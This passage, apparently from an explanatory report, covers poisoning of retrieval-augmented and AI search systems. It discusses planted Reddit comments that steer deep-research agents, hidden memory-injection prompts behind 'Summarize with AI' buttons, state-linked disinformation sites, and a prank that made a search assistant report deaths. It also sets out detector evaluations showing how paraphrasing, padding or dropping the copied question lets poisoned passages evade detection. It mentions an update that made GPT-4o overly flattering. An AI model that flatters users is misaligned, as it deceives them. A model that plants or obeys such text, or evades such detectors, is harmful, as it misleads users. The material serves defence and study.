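The two conversation tests were small, with 50 and 41 pairs of true and false facts. Going by the percentages, the gate let through 15 of the 50 false facts in the first test and 22 of the 41 in the second. The three other models the researchers tried did better, reducing the false share on LoCoMo-Contam to between 19% and 30%.

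The rarer errors are, the more true facts the gate rejects for each false one it blocks. Suppose the company's assistant proposes 1,000 facts, 50 of them false, and the gate performs as Qwen did on LoCoMo-Contam. It would block 35 false facts and reject 399 true ones, and the share of false facts in memory would fall from 5% to just under 3%.

Zhang and Li also describe errors that compound over time, but their test doesn't show the share of false facts growing. In the memory without a gate, it stayed at 50% over 100 turns. They supplied the facts themselves, so a wrong answer never produced a new false fact.

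In *Bidirectional RAG*, Chinthala (2025), an independent researcher, proposed three checks that a whole answer must pass before the system adds it to a shared corpus. A second model estimates how strongly the retrieved documents support each sentence, and the average score must be at least 0.65. The answer's citations must refer to documents the system retrieved, and the answer must differ enough from everything already in the corpus.

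An average can hide a single false sentence. If four sentences score 0.9 and the fifth scores 0, the answer averages 0.72 and passes. The check also depends on the retrieved documents being right. When the assistant retrieves the ticket with its wrong answer about gifts and repeats that answer, the ticket fully supports the new answer. ConsistencyGate has the same weakness.

In December 2025, Chinthala tested the method on four sets of questions with a small model, Llama 3.2 3B:

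| System | Answers added | Questions with a close match in the corpus | Citation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No write-back | 0 | 20% | 58% |
| Write-back with checks | 140 | 41% | 33% |
| Write-back of every answer | 500 | 71% | 17% |

Chinthala describes the method as safe but didn't measure whether the stored answers were true. The rise in close matches doesn't show that they were, because a stored answer tends to lie near similar questions whether it is right or wrong. The test was also too short to show whether errors would build up.

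### What slows the loop

Fresh human text weakens the loop, and the worked model can show by how much. If a fraction $f$ of each round's pool is new human text and the preference is 2, the update becomes

$$p_{n+1} = (1-f)\,\frac{2p_n}{1+p_n}$$

When the fraction $f$ of fresh text is below one half, the self-written share settles at $1 - 2f$, which is 80% with 10% fresh text and 50% with 25%. When $f$ is one half or more, the share gradually falls to zero. If the preference is 3, about two-thirds of the pool must be fresh text in every round for the share to fall to zero.

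People may not write that text soon enough. In *Information Retrieval in the Age of Generative AI*, Garetto, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) modelled how good and bad answers to a new question spread between the web, a search engine and a language model. They concluded that the use of generative AI can outpace human verification. They also analysed Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and found that good answers take a lot of time and effort. For the invented company, the riskiest period is probably just after a policy change, when the wiki has no page on it yet and the assistant's guess may be the only text available.

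A company can label AI-written text more easily than a web search engine can, because it can record which texts its own assistant wrote when it stores them. It can then leave those texts out of retrieval, or use them only when no human-written source exists, and monitor how much of each answer's context the assistant wrote. But the label is lost if an employee copies an answer into a wiki page.

A web search engine can only estimate whether a person or a model wrote a page. Chen and colleagues tried removing texts that a detector classified as machine-written. After ten rounds on Natural Questions, more than 30% of the top-five results were still human-written, but the models' accuracy fell on all four benchmarks, by over 14% on TriviaQA. They suggest that the detector also removed useful human documents. A filter that removed very similar texts kept accuracy steady or improved it, but preserved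 fewer human documents. Neither filter would stop a person from rewriting a chatbot's answer in their own words.

Better rankers can help with careless or irrelevant text, as the NAVER test suggests, but a language model ranker in that test also favoured fluent articles that closely matched the question. The wrong answer about gifts could be fluent and relevant, so the company would have to check it against the returns policy to catch the error. The company could also make the assistant retrieve that policy for every question about returns, even when old tickets rank above it.

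## Has this happened to deployed systems?

People have manipulated the answers of live AI products, mostly in tests and pranks. Known attempts far outnumber known successes, and there is almost no public evidence that anyone lost money or was physically harmed because of planted text. Nearly all the known cases involve products that search the public web, so we can learn little from them about a private index like the invented company's.

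### A blog post about hot dogs

In early 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tested a tip that one blog post could change what chatbots say. As he recounted in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he wrote an article on his personal website about which technology journalists are best at eating hot dogs, based on a supposed contest in South Dakota. Although the site gets little traffic, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini began presenting him as a champion.

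Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that the work took about 20 minutes and that almost nobody searches for this subject, so his page had hardly any competition for a place in the model's context. The test confirms that a single page can determine a live product's answer when no other page contradicts it. A false claim about a well-known bank would have to compete with thousands of accurate pages.

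Google has since extended its spam policies to its AI answers, which gives it a stated reason to act against pages written to manipulate those answers. It can act only after it has found such a page.

### Deep-research agents and Reddit comments

A deep-research agent splits a question into many web searches and writes a cited report from the results. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, May 2026, later revised) tested whether a short comment on a public page could change such reports.

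The researchers chose 199 topics that people often discuss on public forums and where manipulation could do harm. A language model rephrased their starting questions. They then sampled 11 groups of related questions, 176 in all, on subjects such as cancelling a Comcast contract, antivirus software and brunch in Detroit. The sample favours topics on which the attack is likely to work, and they don't present it as typical of web searches.

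An attacker can't predict which searches an agent will run, but some pages come up again and again. The researchers measured this with a recurrence score. For a page $u$ and a group of questions $Q$, it is the share of questions for which the agent retrieves the page:

$$\rho(u; Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \mathbf{1}[u \in R(q)]$$

Here $R(q)$ is the set of pages retrieved for question $q$. One video comparing vacuum cleaners scored 1 with one of the agents, because it came up for all 11 questions in its group. Sites where the public can post, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, supplied 17 to 23% of all retrieved pages, and more than half of those pages came from Reddit.

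The researchers attacked three open research systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all using Google search results and the small model GPT-4o mini. For each system and group of questions, they picked the publicly editable page the system had retrieved most often in normal runs. They then ran the questions again while a program intercepted the search results. Whenever the chosen page came up, the program added text promoting an invented restaurant, app or service; otherwise it changed nothing.

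In the main test, the systems received only the short snippet that a search engine shows under each result, typically about 25 words. The program added about 13 words to it. An attack succeeds if the report mentions the invented name ($M$), which in these tests happened only when the agent had received the altered snippet ($E$), so

$$\Pr[M] = \Pr[E] \, \Pr[M \mid E]$$

| System | Agent received the altered snippet | Report mentioned the name, when the agent received it | Report mentioned the name, all runs |
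|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The study became best known for its result with the 13-word text. The abstract gives a citation rate of 38 to 51%, but the detailed results show that this is the share of reports that mentioned the name when the agent had received the altered snippet. Across all runs, the share was 22 to 37%. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reported that such a text is often enough to manipulate the agents behind tools like ChatGPT and Google's AI search. The researchers attacked neither product and posted nothing on Reddit or any other site, because they considered it unethical to publish false content on the live web.

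They did run the 176 questions through OpenAI's and Google's commercial deep-research agents to see which pages the agents cited. Publicly editable pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% (three of 748) in OpenAI's product. The commercial agents may therefore differ widely in how exposed they are, although a page can influence a report without being cited.

The snippet test also gave the attacker an advantage over a real commenter. The program put the 13 words straight into the snippet, whereas a commenter can't control which lines of a long thread a search engine quotes. In a second test, the systems read whole Reddit threads, and the program added about 130 words at the end of up to three of them. The added text made up at most 4% of the retrieved text, yet 18 to 31% of all reports mentioned the invented name. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the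 snippet, though this version needed ten times as much text and more pages.

When the agents received the altered snippet, 45 to 100% of reports on roadside assistance mentioned the invented company, compared with 0 to 30% of reports on cryptocurrencies. In a later test with 460 questions adapted from Reddit posts about supplements and experimental compounds, 10% of Co-STORM's reports named a compound that doesn't exist.

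Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how long a planted comment would survive moderation or how soon a search engine would pick it up. They chose their target pages from the agents' own search records, while someone attacking a commercial product would have to guess which pages to target from public search results. The finding that roughly one STORM report in three repeated an invented name is best read as what could happen after a comment has survived moderation and reached the search results.

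Blocking the eight main public posting sites would remove this route. When the researchers blocked them in Co-STORM, an automatic quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that the score doesn't reflect the loss of personal experience, which people often want from Reddit, but they didn't measure that loss.

### Companies that try to steer chatbots

Some companies already try this. In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a large Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. The moderators said companies selling these products were secretly posting there so that chatbots would pick up the posts, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers*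 (2026) describes the effort as coordinated. The moderators' account is good evidence that companies tried this but only weak evidence that it worked, because the moderators could see the posts but not the chatbots' answers.

Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) reports a different kind of attempt, aimed at what an assistant remembers about its user. Some companies' websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. The request asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. If the assistant stores that instruction, it can affect later conversations.

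Microsoft's researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct requests of this kind from 31 companies. All were legitimate businesses, in more than a dozen industries including finance, health and legal services, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that companies can add to their websites, which helps explain how it spread.

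The post gives no success rate. According to the post, the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases behaviour reported earlier no longer occurred. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier after such a click is invented. The count of 50 also depends on where Microsoft looked, so it would miss links that were on web pages but never emailed. Each request counted could have reached one person or thousands.

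Each successful link would change only what the assistant remembers for the person who clicked it, while a Reddit comment can reach everyone whose question brings up the page. A user can also delete the stored memory in the assistant's settings, but must first suspect that it is there.

### Do state-linked websites work by volume or by filling gaps?

The largest known attempt to place false claims in front of chatbots may be the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the AI Incident Database's copy of a report by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In February 2025, the project warned that the network seemed to target chatbots more than human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation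 floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Researchers call this tactic LLM grooming.

In March 2025, NewsGuard announced that leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. This suggested that sheer volume worked. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed that explanation after an audit of their own, which they published in October. Their questions produced false claims only 5% of the time. The chatbots referred to Pravda sites in 8% of answers, and most of those answers debunked the claims, as the researchers wrote in Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*

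The references appeared mainly in answers to questions that mainstream outlets had hardly covered. The researchers therefore attribute them to data voids, subjects with little reliable information online. A chatbot that finds no better source may use a doubtful site even if nobody has tried to influence the chatbot.

The 33% and 5% rates come from different questions. NewsGuard asked about claims that it knew the network had spread, which is a sensible way to look for a weakness but a poor way to estimate how often ordinary users encounter one. Alyukov and colleagues describe their audit as preliminary and narrow in focus, so their 5% isn't a general rate either. Neither audit can separate the two explanations, because neither varied the number of false or reliable pages while keeping everything else the same.

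The explanations are also more compatible than the dispute suggests. Web pages compete for a few places in a chatbot's context, just as chunks compete for the top-k. Another thousand copies of a false story make no difference if enough reliable pages rank first to fill those places, but if only one reliable page exists, the copies can take the rest.

*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may deliberately target data voids. An analysis in Lawfare attributes some failures to stories spread through many fringe sites and others to direct attempts to corrupt AI systems. NPR reports that a working paper by Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when doubtful sources are plentiful and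 reliable ones are scarce.

In a later NewsGuard audit, six of ten chatbots presented an invented story about the speaker of Moldova's parliament as fact, according to The Decoder. News coverage of politics probably has more gaps in a small country than in a large one, but the error also required someone to write the story. Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda websites in March 2025, but then began citing the network's posts on the Russian social media platform VK. Blocking a list of websites isn't enough if the same text is available elsewhere.

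The most recent test is more reassuring. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots with web access in July 2026 on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran since December 2025. They asked each chatbot two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. The chatbots correctly debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

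NPR also compared AI tools with ordinary search. It counted a page of search results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the false story, and an AI answer as a failure if it didn't challenge the story at all. By these measures, chatbots failed less often than search results, while the AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the answers counted as failures still gave useful context.

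State-aligned sites appeared more often in the answers where Anthropic's Claude failed than in those where it succeeded. The bad sources may have led to the bad answers, but a shortage of good sources could explain both the failures and the presence of these sites. Citations are also an imperfect guide to where a claim came from. NPR mentions a study from Washington University in St. Louis in which about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries had no support in the pages cited.

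Thirty English questions can't settle the matter for other languages. In another study that NPR describes, published in *Nature*, researchers found that models gave more favourable answers about China's government when asked in Chinese. They link this to the state's control of the media, and found the same pattern for other countries with little press freedom. Such control leads to many state-approved pages and few independent ones, so the two explanations are hard to separate here too.

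### What reached ordinary users

The clearest case of a deliberate falsehood in a deployed product's answers involved DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes AI summaries above search results. It stated that President Donald Trump and Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* dates the incident to June 25, 2026.

The story came from r/poisonai, a Reddit group whose members invent absurd claims to fool AI systems and pretend in the comments that the claims are true. The group has about 45,000 members, according to RTVI's detailed Russian-language account, *Обманутый пользователями соцсети ИИ "похоронил" Трампа*. A fake news site posing as a local station in West Virginia turned the joke into an article, which Search Assist cited. Search Assist also cited a real ABC News report about an Ohio man who had died of rabies, but that report mentioned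 neither politician. The claim seemed to have two sources, one of them a national broadcaster, to a reader who didn't open the links.

DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature, and corrected the answer. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* confirms that the false answer no longer appears. This case goes further than the hot dog test because the false claim was about two of the most widely covered people in the world. Yet reliable sources rarely report that a living person has not died of rabies, so a strange enough claim can go uncontradicted even when it is about someone famous.

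The database lists the two politicians and the American public among those allegedly harmed. The published accounts don't describe anyone who acted on the answer, and a user could disprove it in seconds. A false refund rule or a made-up supplement would be harder to notice and more likely to harm someone.

Old jokes can have the same effect without a campaign. Google's AI summaries once recommended putting glue in pizza sauce, and Zhang and colleagues trace this advice to an 11-year-old Reddit joke. The summaries didn't exist when the joke was written, so whoever posted it can hardly have meant to influence them.

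The best-documented case of user feedback changing a deployed model also involved no attacker. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw it because the model had become too agreeable. OpenAI wrote that May that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

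OpenAI's automatic tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The episode confirms that honest ratings can make a live model worse and that ordinary quality checks can miss the problem. It doesn't show that an attacker could do the same with false votes.

### Why private indexes are different

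None of these success rates applies to the invented company's assistant, because a private index is harder to poison. Only employees can edit the company's wiki, while anyone can post on Reddit or start a website. The attack in the deep-research study also begins by finding pages that come up often in public search results, and an attacker can't search a private index directly.

Once a false text is in a private index, however, it may rank highly more easily than it would in a web search. A search engine can weigh a site's reputation and the links that point to it, whereas a basic vector search ranks chunks only by similarity. The company may also have only one page about refunds, while the web has thousands about a major news story. Most questions about the company's own rules therefore fall into something like a data void, where few other texts compete with a planted support ticket.

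Outsiders can't check for this either. NPR could put the same questions to six public chatbots and publish the results, but no journalist can do that with an assistant that only a company's employees use. A wrong answer caused by text a customer planted also looks much the same as one caused by a wiki page an employee forgot to update.

There appears to be no confirmed public case of someone planting a passage in a company's private index and changing an answer that people relied on. The known candidates do not fit this description. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) describes a shared document with hidden instructions that later lead an assistant to alter its memory, but Microsoft labels the scenario hypothetical. Lasso recovered GitHub pages through Bing's cache, but that was a leak from a public search index, not manipulation of a private one.

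The lack of public cases could mean that such attacks are rare, that companies don't notice them, or that companies don't disclose them. Public evidence doesn't show which. A company that keeps no record of where each chunk came from might find a false refund rule in its own index and still be unable to tell whether an attacker planted it.

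## How well do detectors find poisoned passages?

A detector gives each passage a score and flags those that pass a threshold. It can run when a passage enters the index or when the system retrieves it for a question. Most published detectors run at retrieval and remove suspicious passages before they reach the language model.

### What the detectors measure

A perplexity filter looks for improbable wording. A small language model such as GPT-2 gives each word $w_i$ a probability based on the words before it, and the filter averages the negative logarithms:

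$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \Pr[w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}]$$

High perplexity means that text is hard to predict. Checking for it should catch the incoherent text that Zhong and colleagues tuned for retrieval. It does little against planted text written by a language model, which is often more fluent than a genuine web page, as Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRIS*.

Other filters look for repetition, since attacks such as PoisonedRAG plant several texts for each question. These texts often share phrases or a template, so their embeddings lie close together, as *SeCon-RAG* (2025) explains. The simplest filters compare hashes or embeddings to find near-duplicates. *TrustRAG* (2025) sorts the retrieved passages into two groups with k-means, which puts each embedding in the group with the nearest average. It then treats an unusually tight group as suspicious. RAGDefender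 estimates how many of the retrieved passages are planted and removes that many, choosing those most similar to each other.

Repetition is a poor sign of poisoning when the attacker plants only one passage. TrustRAG keeps a group that contains one malicious passage among clean ones, because removing the group would discard the clean ones too. Clean passages can also repeat each other. At the invented company, a hundred tickets that quote the same refund rule would form a tight cluster.

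RAGuard, which Cheng and colleagues published in 2025, looks for outliers in two measurements. It splits a passage in half and compares how predictable the halves are, and it measures how similar the passage is to the question. A false statement with a copy of the question attached can be unusual on both. (Another system called *RAGuard* (2026) instead trains the retriever to rank poisoned passages lower.)

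Directional Relative Shift (DRS) uses the fact that clean embeddings vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. If clean texts stay between −0.01 and 0.01 in one direction, a passage at 0.05 stands out, even if its whole embedding is close to theirs. Attention filters work inside the language model. They rely on the observation that malicious passages often draw unusually high attention scores, according to *InceptionRAG* (2026).

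Contradiction checks use a natural language inference (NLI) model to classify whether the claims in two passages agree, contradict each other or do neither. *Trustworthy RAG* (August 2026) reported that such a check raised no false alarms but needed other signals to find most of the poison. The paper also found that some poisoned passages could not be caught at any threshold, because recognizing them required knowledge from outside the corpus. Even when the check finds a contradiction, such as a ticket that gives 40 days and a wiki that gives 14, it can't identify which passage is wrong.

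### A good ranking can hide a bad decision

Researchers often summarize a detector with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned passage $p$ gets a higher suspicion score $s$ than a randomly chosen clean passage $c$, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr[s(p) > s(c)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr[s(p) = s(c)]$$

A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC measures only the order of the scores, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. A deployed detector has to use a particular threshold, called an operating point, which has its own miss rate and false-positive rate.

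Suppose a detector flags every passage that scores above 0.5. Five clean passages score between 0.02 and 0.10. The attacker then changes how they write the poisoned passages.

| Poisoned passages | Scores | AUROC | Missed at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.92, 0.95, 0.97 | 15/15 = 1 | 0 of 3 |
| New wording | 0.08, 0.20, 0.30 | 14/15 ≈ 0.93 | 3 of 3 |

With the new wording, the detector catches none of the poisoned passages, even though the poisoned passage still scores higher than the clean one in 14 of the 15 pairs. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 would catch two of the three poisoned passages without a false alarm. Lowering it to 0.07 would catch all three but wrongly flag one of the five clean passages. The team can adjust the threshold this way only if it knows the scores have shifted.

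### The question inside the poisoned passage

*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, October 2026) examines how much detectors depend on giveaways such as the copy of the target question in PoisonedRAG's black-box texts.

A survey of 21 published evaluations of defences found that eight demonstrably used poisoned passages that contained the question. Five used passages with another giveaway, such as unusual length or a phrase repeated up to ten times. In one of these five, every clean passage had 100 words and the poisoned ones had 119 to 162, so a detector that only counted words would have had an AUROC of 0.999. Two evaluations used passages without the question, and the published material didn't show which kind the other six used. Twelve of the 21 gave no false-positive rate at the operating point, so readers can't tell how many clean passages those defences removed to get their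 results.

Kumar and Sahaym then tested seven published methods and a detector of their own on the same passages. They used a corpus of 24,295 documents, a retriever that returned ten candidates per question, and the original PoisonedRAG texts for Natural Questions. They ran each method on the texts as PoisonedRAG inserts them, then again with only the copied question deleted. The retriever returned 93% of the shortened texts for their target questions, down from 99%, so an attacker would lose little by leaving the question out.

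| Method | Poison missed, with the question | Clean passages flagged | Poison missed, without the question | Clean passages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100% | 0.5% | 100% | 0.5% |
| Near-duplicates | 67.8% | 0.5% | 98.9% | 0.9% |
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 6.5% | 76.3% | 6.1% |
| DRS | 85.4% | 15.4% | 93.0% | 16.4% |
| TrustRAG, clustering stage | 0% | 14.9% | 7.0% | 15.3% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 2.5% | 17.2% | 11.7% |
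| Contradiction check | 93.5% | 45.8% | 86.6% | 38.8% |
| Search for the question's text | 0% | 2.5% | 88.2% | 2.3% |

The last row, included only for comparison, is a program that checks whether the passage contains the question. It caught all the original poisoned passages with few false alarms, and none of the published methods did as well on both counts. RAGuard's performance dropped the most when the poisoned passages no longer contained the question. Its AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758, so both its ranking and its decisions got worse.

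Deleting the question affected the two clustering methods less because they detect five similar passages, which stay similar without it. Kumar and Sahaym confirmed this using the original software of both systems. On the ten-candidate set, TrustRAG removed 99.6% of the poisoned passages that included the question and 98.0% of those that didn't. It also removed 12% of the clean passages.

That success looks less useful when the system retrieves only five passages. When the planted texts included the question, they filled all five places for 86 of 100 questions, and TrustRAG removed everything it received for 84 of them, leaving the language model no documents to answer from. This is better than a false answer, but the user still received no information from the corpus, which a count of removed poison doesn't measure.

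The contradiction check did badly for a related reason. It keeps the largest group of passages that don't contradict each other. The five planted texts agreed with one another and could easily form the largest group among ten candidates, so the filter kept them and discarded clean passages.

### Length as a giveaway

On a medical corpus, the planted texts could also be detected by their length. Their median was 42 words, and all of them were shorter than almost every clean document. Kumar and Sahaym padded them to normal length and left the false claim unchanged. To isolate the effect of length, they used real sentences with the words shuffled into nonsense as padding.

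Their own detector, a small neural network, separated poison from clean text perfectly before the padding was added. Afterwards its AUROC was still 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of the poison at its usual threshold. With a threshold set to flag 5% of clean passages, it would have missed 32.1%. The detector had learned to treat short documents as suspicious, so padding the poisoned ones lowered their scores, though most still scored higher than most clean passages. TrustRAG's clustering stage missed none of the poison before the padding and 82.7% after it, probably because the padding made the planted texts less alike.

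Changing the threshold can't help if the detector no longer ranks poisoned passages above clean ones. When Kumar and Sahaym removed the question and the length difference from the poisoned texts, their detector's AUROC on the medical corpus fell to 0.503, which is no better than guessing. That edit also weakened the attack, since only 18% of the altered texts still reached the top ten. A more dangerous version changed only the relevant fact in a real passage. On Natural Questions, the retriever returned 86% of these passages, and the detector missed 94.8% of them. For the invented company, this would be a copy of the refund page with "14 days" changed to "40 days".

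### How far these results reach

Kumar and Sahaym offer their detector only as an object of study, and an attacker who tuned passages to evade it got 97.7% of them through. Their results also depend partly on the model they chose. A different type of classifier, given the same inputs, still caught all the padded medical texts, but it also failed when they removed both giveaways.

The tests were small, with 21,000 to 34,000 documents and only 40 evaluation questions per corpus. They used one retriever and no reranker. Only the poisoned passages for Natural Questions were the attackers' own text. The researchers generated those for the medical, financial and legal corpora from published templates, which may have made them easier to detect. Apart from TrustRAG and RAGDefender, the researchers tested the published methods, including RAGuard, only in their own re-implementations.

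They report that in an earlier draft they fitted one such version of DRS to 199 clean documents, too few for embeddings with 384 dimensions, and it flagged 94.5% of clean medical passages. With enough documents, the rate fell to 3.5%. A company that fits DRS to a small sample could make the same mistake.

The paper proposes two quick measurements of any set of poisoned passages that don't require running a detector. They are how many passages contain the target question and how many fall within the normal length range. These measurements predicted fairly well which of the four corpora would make detectors look nearly perfect, though four corpora are too few to establish this pattern. They predicted individual results poorly, pointing the wrong way in 40 of 90 combinations of corpus, attack and defence. The comparison with and without the question is stronger evidence because it used the original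 texts and changed only whether the question was present.

False-positive rates varied widely between corpora too. With the same settings, TrustRAG's clustering stage flagged 1.4% of clean passages in the medical corpus but 66.5% in the financial one. A company therefore has to measure the rate on its own documents.

### What other tests found

An earlier and broader comparison, *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, May 2025), introduced RAG Security Bench, which tests 13 attacks and seven defences on 15 datasets. In its tests, detectors had "negligible impact" on most attacks. Changes to prompts or retrieval helped against attacks that make a system refuse to answer, but did little against attacks that make it give a specific false answer. Combining detection with other measures worked best, but only partly stopped the attacks.

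According to Kumar and Sahaym, the benchmark's poisoned passages also contained the target question. That makes the detectors' poor results more striking, because the question is the easiest sign of poisoning to detect.

The benchmark's most encouraging result came from adding more texts with the correct answer to the corpus, rather than from a detector. This cut PoisonedRAG's black-box success rate from 62% to 11% on Natural Questions and from 81% to 20% on HotpotQA. It worked less well against CorruptRAG, whose stronger variant still succeeded half the time on the enlarged Natural Questions corpus. A company can apply this by stating an important rule on several official pages, but it must then update all of them when the rule changes.

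Newer papers report much better detection. TRIS combines clustering, a filter for repeated questions and a language model that checks each passage. In tests with 100 questions per benchmark, it cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS MARCO. Most of the reduction came from the filter for repeated questions, which alone cut the rate on Natural Questions to 4%.

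Bin Munir and colleagues then had the attacker paraphrase the question. Nearly all the planted texts still reached the top 50, and the filter removed almost none of them. With the clustering and the filter, the attack succeeded 32% of the time on Natural Questions. That fell to 15% when the language model also checked every passage, which added 16 to 19 seconds to each answer. Because this check compares passages with what the model learned in training, the researchers also tested it on ten questions about later events. It abstained on all ten, and would presumably also abstain on questions about the company's refund terms.

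A rival defence's settings can also greatly affect the comparison. In the main test, RobustRAG answered only 5% of HotpotQA questions correctly under attack. In a smaller test with a different threshold, it answered 67% correctly and the attack succeeded 3% of the time, both better than TRIS. Part of the difference remains unexplained, because RobustRAG also did much better in the smaller test at its original setting.

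*GuardRAG* (October 2026) reports removing at least 95% of poisoned documents on average under each of two attacks. With GPT-4o and five planted passages per question, the attack succeeded 0 to 8% of the time with GuardRAG in place, depending on the benchmark, and 23 to 40% of the time with no defence. The undefended rate is far below the 92% or more that PoisonedRAG originally reported against GPT-4, so the test doesn't show how well GuardRAG works against an attack that usually succeeds.

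These results are hard to compare because the attacks, settings and pipelines differ. It is safer to assume only that a detector works on poison similar to what it was tested on. The detector in the study of provisional visibility showed the same pattern when the attacker wrote the passages differently. In their survey, Xu and colleagues call this a signal mismatch, because defences often rely on poison looking abnormal, while newer attacks use text that fits the corpus. They also found that 31 of 64 attack papers address questions the attacker doesn't know in advance, compared with 2 of 56 defence papers.

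An attacker can also make each document harder to detect by spreading a false claim across several. In *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) used five documents, each by default about 80% harmless text. One document might only make the false answer seem plausible, while another mentions it in passing. In tests of 108 configurations, each document showed weaker signs of poisoning than an ordinary planted text, but the attack depended on several of them reaching the model together. Retrieving more passages therefore made the attack more likely to work, whereas in a PoisonedRAG attack it dilutes a fixed number of planted texts.

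### Why most alarms are false

Test sets usually contain far more poison than a real index. In Kumar and Sahaym's experiments, planted texts made up between 9% and 75% of the retrieved candidates. Suppose that 5 of the invented company's 5,000 new or changed chunks in a week are poisoned, and that its detector catches 90% of poisoned chunks and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. It will on average raise

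$$5 \times 0.90 = 4.5 \text{ true alarms} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 4{,}995 \times 0.05 \approx 250 \text{ false alarms}$$

The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{4.5}{4.5 + 250} \approx 1.8\%$$

Most of the detector's alarms are false, even though it rarely flags a clean chunk, because clean chunks outnumber poisoned ones by 999 to 1. The table shows how the result changes with the operating point. Its last row uses the rates that the re-implemented RAGuard achieved without the copied question. Those rates come from passages that a search had already selected, so they may not carry over to a weekly batch.

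| Poison caught | Clean chunks flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 4.5 | 250 | 1.8% |
| 90% | 1% | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 4.5 | 5 | 47% |
| 23.7% | 6.1% | 1.2 | 305 | 0.4% |

Whether 1.8% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If an employee checks each flagged chunk for one minute, 254 alarms take a little over four hours. That is 95% less work than reading all 5,000 chunks, and the detector still finds most of the poison. If the software deletes every flagged chunk, the company loses about 250 clean chunks a week, which may include a new refund rule.

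A standard rule for unequal costs, which Kumar and Sahaym also use, makes this choice explicit. If a missed poisoned passage costs $\rho$ times as much as a wrongly blocked clean one, the software should block a passage when its probability of being poisoned is at least

$$\frac{1}{1 + \rho}$$

If the company knows only that 1.8% of alarms are real, automatic blocking does more good than harm only if missing a poisoned page is at least 55 times as harmful as wrongly blocking a clean one. The ratio may be that high for a page with payment instructions but not for one with office opening hours.

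Benchmarks with obvious poison can't show whether a threshold is well chosen. In 12 of Kumar and Sahaym's 26 test conditions, three thresholds led to identical decisions on every passage, although one was fixed, one was based on cost, and one was based on both cost and source. Most scores were so close to 0 or 1 that moving the threshold between them made no difference.

False alarms also add up within a single answer. If a filter wrongly removes 5% of clean passages, and its errors are independent, then an ordinary question that retrieves ten clean passages loses at least one of them about 40% of the time:

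$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

Losing one passage may not matter if the other nine say the same thing, but for the company's refund question, the missing passage may be the only correct one.

### Limiting each passage's influence

Another approach limits the effect of poisoned passages instead of trying to detect them. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose RobustRAG, which gives the retrieved passages to the language model in separate groups, often one passage at a time, and combines the answers. A planted passage can then affect only its own group's answer. One version counts how many answers contain each keyword, keeps the frequent keywords and has the model write a final answer from them. Repeating a false claim within a passage has no extra effect, because each keyword counts only once per answer.

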